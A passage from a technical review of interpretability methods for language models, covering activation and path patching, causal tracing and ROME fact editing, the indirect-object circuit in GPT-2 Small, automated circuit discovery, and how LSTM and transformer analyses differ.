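This is the reverse change in Pearl's general relation, so the gain equals the total effect of the corruption minus its direct effect, where the direct effect is Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean). The two experiments therefore agree only under the no-interaction condition from the gender bias study. Meng and colleagues' use of "indirect effect" still fits Pearl's definition if the corrupted prompt is the starting point and the change is a return to the clean prompt.

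Logic gates make the disagreement as large as possible. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output depends only on them.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Loss from corrupting A | Gain from restoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½A + ½B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, corrupting A alone changes the output from 1 to 0, but restoring A alone doesn't change it back because B is still 0. The direct effect is 1, so the total effect minus the direct effect is 0. In the OR gate, corrupting A alone doesn't change the output because B is still 1, but restoring A alone returns the output to 1. The direct effect is 0, so the difference is 1. Pearl's example of a patient who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin is an AND gate.

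If corrupting A makes the output worse, A is necessary for the output when everything else has its clean value. If restoring A improves the output, A is sufficient, at least in part, when everything else comes from the corrupted run. A may still be involved if either experiment has no effect, because researchers who only restore can miss components that work in combination, and those who only corrupt can miss components that have a substitute.

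Heimersheim and Nanda add the example of an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its stored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoring the head alone fails, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run stops the model from producing "Prize". A successful restoration can therefore identify a late component without identifying the earlier ones it depends on.

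Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL shows that the state with a strong effect at the end of the subject's name holds enough information to recover much of the correct answer's probability, but not that the model would fail without it.

### How the corruption and the score affect the result

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components a patching experiment can find. If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds components that depend on which landmark is named. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find components that track the language. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" would find components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

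Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption. They either added noise, as Meng and colleagues had, or used 145 pairs of prompts in which a similar subject replaced the original, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

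The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with a similar subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the replacement prompts gave the sharper peak. The researchers suspect that noise puts the network into states it would never reach on ordinary text, but they do not conclude that the noise results are wrong.

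The two corruptions also remove different information. "The Colosseum" and "The Eiffel Tower" are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so patching between them cannot reveal activations that encode only what they have in common. Noise can destroy that shared information too, and restoring it may then help. This could account for some of the difference between the peaks.

The choice of score changed the conclusion about token positions. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject's name.

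| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly dominates when effects are measured by probability, but when they are measured by logit difference, it leads only slightly with one corruption and falls behind with the other. Its special role therefore depends partly on Meng and colleagues' decision to measure probability.

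Probabilities exaggerate some effects because the same change in the logits can shift a probability by a lot or a little, depending on its starting value. If a patch adds 2 to the right answer's logit and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies the odds of that answer by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 27% to 73%, but a probability of 0.2% only to 1.5%, so a component can look decisive in the first case and negligible in the second even though it contributes the same amount to the logits in both.

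Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than 3 percentage points. The logit difference has no such floor, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer it.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve merely when the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit of 2 and "Paris" a logit of 6, and a patch does so much damage that "Paris" also falls to 2. The difference rises from −4 to 0. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, the recovery score is 0.5, even though the logit for "Rome" hasn't risen. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and comparing several scores.

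Patching several layers together can also sharpen a peak. Using noise as the corruption and probability as the score, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten MLP layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Most other combinations of corruption and score also gave peaks higher than the sum, typically by at least 20%. This is possibly because the MLPs after a single restored layer still add corrupted information, whereas restoring a window of layers prevents this. A peak from a ten-layer window is evidence about those ten layers together, and the layer at its centre may have no special role.

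### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. An inner vector k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk is the information that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they find the subject's key k\* and calculate an output v\* that makes "Paris" likely. They then replace W with

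W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token. They carried over best to rephrased prompts in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the tracing results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

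The agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before)),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits, and yet the edits worked.

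They also predicted the rewrite score by regression. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores at the other layers varied too little for any measure to predict much, and the last layer probably accounts for most of what the choice of layer explained.

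However, this ceiling does not fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts or on related facts that should stay the same. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more room for another predictor, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The tracing effect added most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the situation most like causal tracing.

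Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible in a transformer, where each MLP adds its output to the same residual stream. A strong signal for "Paris" from layer 5 can outweigh information about Seattle that enters at layer 16. Tracing finds where the unedited model carries a fact, but an edit may also take effect from other layers. They still accept that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last subject token.

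A successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact if edits far from that location can also work. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with edits to a model's internal activations. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, and the best edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. This weakens ROME's success as evidence for Meng and colleagues' claim about where facts are stored, although their comparison across layers and positions is better evidence than one successful edit.

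In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied that location does matter if researchers find it by other means. They fine-tuned only selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Choosing the components by causal tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. They got better results by fine-tuning the MLPs that look up the fact. For athletes, they identified these MLPs by finding the layers where a probe's accuracy for the sport rises sharply.

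The advantage was clearest when they tried to undo the edits by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Only one of their tasks allowed this comparison, because relearning was too easy or too hard in the others. Edits to the lookup MLPs also did better on multiple-choice questions, both for athletes and for more general facts. The rewrite score uses the original prompt, so it would not show this difference in how well edits last.

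Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that edits rules by updating two groups of layers. In GPT-J, tracing effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances of it.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much accuracy is lost when tracing is used to choose which layer to edit. On a set of biographical facts, edits in GPT-2 XL had an accuracy of 0.83 at the best fixed layer and 0.69 at the layer chosen by tracing. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.68. The gap in GPT-2 XL was much smaller on Meng and colleagues' dataset, where accuracy was 0.99 at the best fixed layer and 0.94 at the layer chosen by tracing. Datta and colleagues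 picked the best layers using the test facts, which slightly inflates the accuracy for those layers, but edits at layers picked using a separate tenth of the data were almost as accurate. They also report that choosing layers by tracing works better than choosing them at random, so tracing gives some information about where to edit.

Tracing is even less reliable for a single prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location was 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. This is only an illustration, but someone who needed to choose one layer to edit that fact would have no clear reason to prefer any of the three.

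The relationship between tracing effects and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by testing edits at different layers and positions.

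## Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Copying an attention head's output from one run to another changes the input of every later component that reads it. If the model's answer changes, the head may have acted on the logits directly, or later heads may have relayed its information. Activation patching measures the combined effect of all these routes.

Suppose head A outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on a contrasting one. A later head B doubles A's output, and the logit difference is the sum of the two heads' outputs. The table shows what happens when different routes carry A's value from the contrasting prompt.

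| Routes that carry A's contrasting value | A's own contribution | B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only from A to the logits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only from A to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In another network, A might add 3 to the logit difference by itself. Replacing A on all routes would again lower the difference from 3 to 0, so ordinary patching gives the same result for both networks. Path patching distinguishes the networks by replacing A on one route at a time.

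### Influence paths in an LSTM

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, had already traced routes through the English LSTM that Lakretz's team studied. They used derivatives. By the chain rule, the influence of the subject's word vector on the logit difference is a sum over paths,

influence = Σ over paths [ Π over steps ∂(next node) / ∂(previous node) ],

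where the nodes are the gates, cell states and hidden states at each word. To isolate grammatical number, they averaged the derivatives over points between the subject's word vector and the midpoint of its singular and plural forms.

The most influential path goes from the subject through the first layer into the second layer's cell state, and stays there until the verb. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet", it carried 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones, which are large shares for one path out of 6,946. Within the second-layer cell state, most of the influence passed through two of the 650 units, the number units 776 and 988.

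Lu and colleagues found that both units were influential for both singular and plural subjects, while the earlier ablations had tied each unit to one number. The two results are compatible if, as the gates suggested, each unit's value is close to zero for the other number. Setting a unit to zero would then have little effect for that number, but changing the subject's number would still change both units.

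Derivatives describe small changes, so Lu and colleagues also tested the path with an intervention. They let the network compute only the parts specific to the subject's path and fixed all other gates and candidate values at their averages. They used averages rather than zeros because a gate set to zero blocks everything that passes through it. Under this intervention, accuracy was 70%, compared with 87% for the intact network. Fixing only the subject's path lowered accuracy to 51%, and fixing only the attractor's path raised it to 93%.

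### Four runs for one path

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching for transformers in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice.

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses prompts built from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. It measures GPT-2 Small's performance by the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time. The contrasting prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They keep the grammar but repeat no name, so no single name is the obvious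 answer.

To measure the effect of one head (the sender) on another component (the receiver), the researchers ran the model four times:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 1 and all other heads frozen at their outputs from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and the rescaling steps, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
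4. Run the original prompt once more, patch the recorded input into the receiver, and recompute everything after it. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 prevents them from passing on the sender's change. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" effect in this method can still pass through an MLP. In run 4 the sender has its original value again and only the receiver's input is different, so any change in the answer must come through the receiver. The researchers averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

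### Backwards from the logits

The search started at the end of the network, with the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

These heads attend mainly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name, applied the transformation the head uses to produce its output, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

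Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight its value vector gets in the head's output. Using path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, the researchers identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

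The S-inhibition heads might direct the name movers' attention away from a particular name or a particular position. Wang and colleagues separated the name signal from the position signal by patching in the four heads' outputs from prompts with different names or a different word order. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Signal about the repeated name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
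|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They fitted these results with

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. It seems to encode a relative position, because longer text before the names made no difference as long as the two occurrences of "John" stayed the same distance apart.

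The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so other heads must already have brought information about the first "John" to that position. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values and keys identified two kinds of head that do this. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, using information that a previous token head has left there. Induction heads generally help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to B after "A B … A" and raising its logit. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John".

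The complete circuit has 26 heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" is repeated |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by another route |
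| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, or 1.1% by Wang and colleagues' count, which treats each head at each token position as separate. The explanation doesn't cover the MLPs, which stay intact throughout. The model still needs them, as removing every MLP after the first layer gave a logit difference of −1.1.

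### Averages, zeros and backup heads

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues had to switch off the heads outside it. They first set those heads' outputs to zero, which gave noisy results. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing the output removes that constant along with any information about the names. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes only what varies between prompts.

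The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Every original prompt repeats a name, so a head that signals that the subject is repeated has much the same output each time. An average over those prompts would preserve the signal, and the head would appear unnecessary even if the model depended on it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the contrasting prompts, where no name is repeated. They averaged each template separately, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

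With this method they switched off all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads had the largest positive direct effects in the intact model. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers switched off, heads that had previously contributed little now wrote the answer. The effects of the negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 even raised the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one.

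The researchers selected eight of the newly active heads as backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off for their effect on the logit difference. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. The others vary more, and two of them attend equally to both names and copy both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

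In an ordinary run, the name movers produce most of the model's preference for the indirect object, but removing them barely reduces that preference because backup heads compensate. Path patching measured the name movers' direct effect because it froze the backup heads. Researchers have since found similar self-repair in other models.

### Three tests of the circuit

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C with all other heads replaced by their averages. The first test, faithfulness, measures how close the two are:

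|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46.

This is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's score.

Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers or the less clear-cut induction and duplicate token heads, had an error of only 0.1, lower than the full circuit's. One likely reason is that it omits the negative name movers, which lower the score.

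Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, a difference of averages, can also hide errors that cancel. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its faithfulness error would be 0, although it would be wrong on every prompt.

The second test, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference

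|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. To see why this is stricter, suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms and either one is enough for the right answer. A circuit with only the first would be perfectly faithful. Removing the first mechanism would then reveal the omission, because the circuit would fail while the model continued to work.

There are too many sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for the 26-head circuit but clearly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. When Wang and colleagues instead built up sets step by step to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the model's original score. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, for example 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and the researchers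 could not explain them. The 26-head circuit therefore fails the completeness test, and the model must use, or be able to use, components that the circuit leaves out.

The third test, minimality, asks whether every head in the circuit matters. For each head v, there should be a set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

Removing each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56. The largest change was 37%, for the duplicate token head 0.1, and the smallest was about 1%, for two of the backup heads. This standard is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head and the formula ignores the direction of the change. For example, with the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This counts in favour of including 9.6, even though removing a name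 mover should lower the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues gathered separate evidence by testing a prediction from the circuit. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model predicted the subject instead of the indirect object 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject. They concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

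In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 Medium. Its negative mover head works differently, attending only to the second occurrence of the subject and lowering that name's logit. They then used path patching on a task where the model reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the indirect-object task. The inhibition heads were active but did not single out the wrong colours. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the indirect-object task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. So at least part of the circuit helps the model choose between words in the prompt more generally.

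### Testing any set of paths

Wang and colleagues looked for important paths one step at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test of a complete hypothesis about which paths from input to output matter. The hypothesis can include any set of paths, and the researcher gives all the others a counterfactual input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

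Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x).

The input x reaches the output by four paths. To control them separately, the researcher expands the network into a tree. Each component that has several readers gets one copy per reader, and so do its own inputs, until every path starts from its own copy of x:

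G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

If all four copies are equal, the tree gives the same output as the network. To test whether f₀'s output affects f₁, the researcher changes only x₃.

For example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input. The original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0, so the ordinary outputs are 3² + 3 = 12 and 0, and the total effect is 12. The unexplained effect is the difference between 12 and the output of the edited network. The proportion explained is 1 minus the unexplained effect divided by the total effect.

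| Paths with the counterfactual input | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ to f₁ | 1² + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 | 33% |
| f₀ directly to the output | 3² + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Both | 1² + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 | 17% |

The last row is ordinary activation patching of f₀. The first two show that most of its effect passes through f₁. For a real model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the unexplained effect over many pairs of inputs,

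average unexplained effect = E[ δ(G(original), G(edited)) ],

where δ measures the size of the difference on each pair. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel, because δ is never negative.

The edited output corresponds to what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, in which the changed input acts along selected paths and all other paths carry the original input. Natural direct and indirect effects only separate the paths through one mediator from all the others, but a path-specific effect allows any division. In path patching, the selected paths are the ones that are unimportant under the hypothesis.

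In the first row of the table, f₀ has to take two values at once, 0 for f₁ and 2 for the output. No medical trial could produce this situation directly, because a patient cannot take one dose of aspirin for one effect and a different dose for another. In a network, the researcher computes f₀ twice. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, but if all unimportant paths use the same counterfactual input, many calculations need to be done only once.

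Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head should attend to "athan" and predict it as the next token. In the simplest account, the head's query depends only on the current token, its value depends only on the token it copies, and its key depends only on a previous-token head. They ran the test on ordinary web text and measured how much the edits changed the model's loss on each token.

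This account explained 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. A score of 0% would mean that it did no better than assuming the heads have no effect at all. The researchers then added paths in several steps:

- Letting all the first-layer heads pass on information about the relevant tokens raised the score to 48.6%.
- Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.
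- One of the two heads also seemed to raise the probability of words that had appeared earlier, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

The simple account describes part of what these heads do, but most of their effect on ordinary text depends on other paths. Even a score of 100% would not show that a hypothesis includes every path the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide an answer by majority vote. Any majority of them fully explains the output, so the test can't detect that the others also vote.

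### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver by hand and interpreted the results before going on to the next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network as a graph and works from the output back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a contrasting prompt. It deletes the connection permanently if

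D(model, circuit without the connection) − D(model, circuit) < τ,

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets.

On the indirect-object task, a run took eight minutes on an A100 graphics processor, while some of the larger runs took several hours. The eight-minute run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and it missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but the resulting circuit of 443 connections also included heads outside the manual circuit.

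Because ACDC tests connections one after another, it can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two connections is enough for the right answer, as in an OR gate, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

ACDC's results depended heavily on the values that replaced the original activations. Conmy and colleagues used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well ACDC separated connections in the indirect-object circuit that researchers had found by hand from the model's other connections. The AUC was 0.87 with activations from contrasting prompts and 0.54 with zeros. But in two tiny transformers built to run known programs, zeros gave a perfect 1.0, while contrasting activations gave 0.68 and 0.20. Circuits found by hand are also an imperfect reference, because the researchers may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones.

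Faster methods estimate the effect of each connection from a gradient. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, give the score for the connection from u to v as

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u and x′_u are u's activations on the original and contrasting prompts and L is the output score. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP, which scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours to find the circuit for a single indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large, and EAP took less than ten seconds.

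The estimates are rough because they assume that the output changes in proportion to the activation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they explained only about 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on one task. EAP nevertheless recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because it only has to rank the connections correctly. A third approach trains a mask over all connections at once. It found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many connections at equal faithfulness, and it also works on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. ACDC remains useful for finding small circuits. When *MechRL* (2026) compared it with a reinforcement-learning method and EAP-IG (a refinement of EAP), ACDC found the smallest circuit that met a fixed faithfulness target for nine of ten behaviours.

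Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduced the number of heads that path patching has to test. Their method, accelerated path patching, first discards heads using a pruning score that takes little compute. The score multiplies the size of a head's weights by the difference between its input activations on the two prompts. A second score, calculated without the contrasting prompts, restores heads that matter but respond similarly to both. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the full method cut the computation needed for path patching by 60% to 93%.

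For the indirect-object task, the table compares the circuits found by an automated version of ordinary path patching with those found by the accelerated version. Performance is the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces. Recall is the percentage of heads in the ordinary circuit that the accelerated version also found.

| Model | Heads, ordinary | Performance, ordinary | Heads, accelerated | Performance, accelerated | Recall |
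|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21 | 96.95 | 19 | 82.47 | 85.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 193 | 92.60 | 92 | 68.33 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 76.33 | 36 | 76.26 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 61.06 | 137 | 61.87 | 74.4 |

In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary and accelerated circuits share 18 heads, but the accelerated one performs 14 percentage points worse, so missing a few heads can greatly reduce performance. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accelerated circuit has only 36 heads and lacks almost half of those in the ordinary circuit, yet it performs equally well. At least one of these two circuits must therefore omit heads that can support the task or include heads that it does not need.

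The circuit with the higher faithfulness score is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same search method. In one set of tests, which replaced activations with those from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, in 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. In these cases the search had found the better circuit, but a researcher who relied on the score would have rejected it.

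## What changed when recurrent states gave way to layers and positions

An LSTM can use earlier words only through the state it carries, while a transformer's attention heads can read from the vector at any earlier position. The same kind of edit can therefore replace an LSTM's whole memory but only a small part of a transformer's.

### What an edit reaches

When an LSTM reads "boys near Pat" and then predicts a verb, its computation forms a chain. "Boys" determines state 1, state 1 and "near" determine state 2, and state 2 and "Pat" determine state 3, which gives the logits. Everything that "boys" contributes to the prediction passes through state 2. If a researcher replaces all of state 2 with its value after "boy near", the network continues exactly as if it had read "boy near Pat".

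In the English LSTM from Gulordava's team, the state consists of h and c in both layers, which is 4 × 650 = 2,600 numbers regardless of sentence length. Editing one unit leaves the rest of the stored information about the sentence in place.

For a transformer with two layers, the graph is a grid. Each word has a residual stream vector at level 0 (its word vector), level 1 (after the first layer) and level 2 (after the second). Arrows run from each vector to the next level at the same position and at every later position. The logits come from the level 2 vector at "Pat". The word "boys" can therefore affect the predicted verb by three routes, through the level 1 vectors at "boys", "near" and "Pat". Replacing the level 1 vector at "near" changes only one of these routes.

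To replace everything the transformer retains from "boys near", a researcher would have to change the vectors at both words at levels 0 and 1. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, this would mean changing 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers for each earlier word. Researchers usually patch a single vector instead, so they must choose both a layer and a position.

Suppose the second layer copies the subject's number from "boys" to "Pat", and a researcher patches in vectors from "boy near Pat".

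| Vector replaced | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|
| "boys", level 1 | changes it |
| "boys", level 2 | none, because no later layer reads this vector |
| "Pat", level 1 | none, because the number has not arrived yet |
| "Pat", level 2 | changes it |

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and 64 numbers per position. The input sentences have one subject, any number of prepositional phrases, and a special token where the verb belongs. Patching recovered none of the logit difference before the first layer and all of it after the second layer's attention step. These results are consistent with patching at the special token, whose word vector is the same in every sentence, so a patch before the first layer would change nothing. Blocking the second layer's attention from that token to the subject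 cut accuracy to about 50% in three of four trained copies. The fourth failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

The LSTM had to preserve the subject's grammatical number through every word before the verb, which is why its gates mattered so much. In most copies of this small transformer, one attention step moves the number from the subject to the verb's position without using the words between them.

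Larger models show a similar movement for another grammatical dependency. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used pairs such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first sentence can end there, but the second still needs an object such as "her". When they copied activations between the two prompts in Pythia-1b, the effect of patching the residual stream at the last word rose sharply around layer 7, counting from 0. The attention heads with the largest effects, 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, were at about the same depth. The pattern was much the same across seven constructions.

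### The LSTM's sentences in GPT-2

To study transformers, Finlayson and colleagues took the sentence templates that Lakretz's team had used in the LSTM study, enlarged the vocabulary and added relative clauses. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six structures.

| Structure | Example with the right verb |
|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like |
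| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses |

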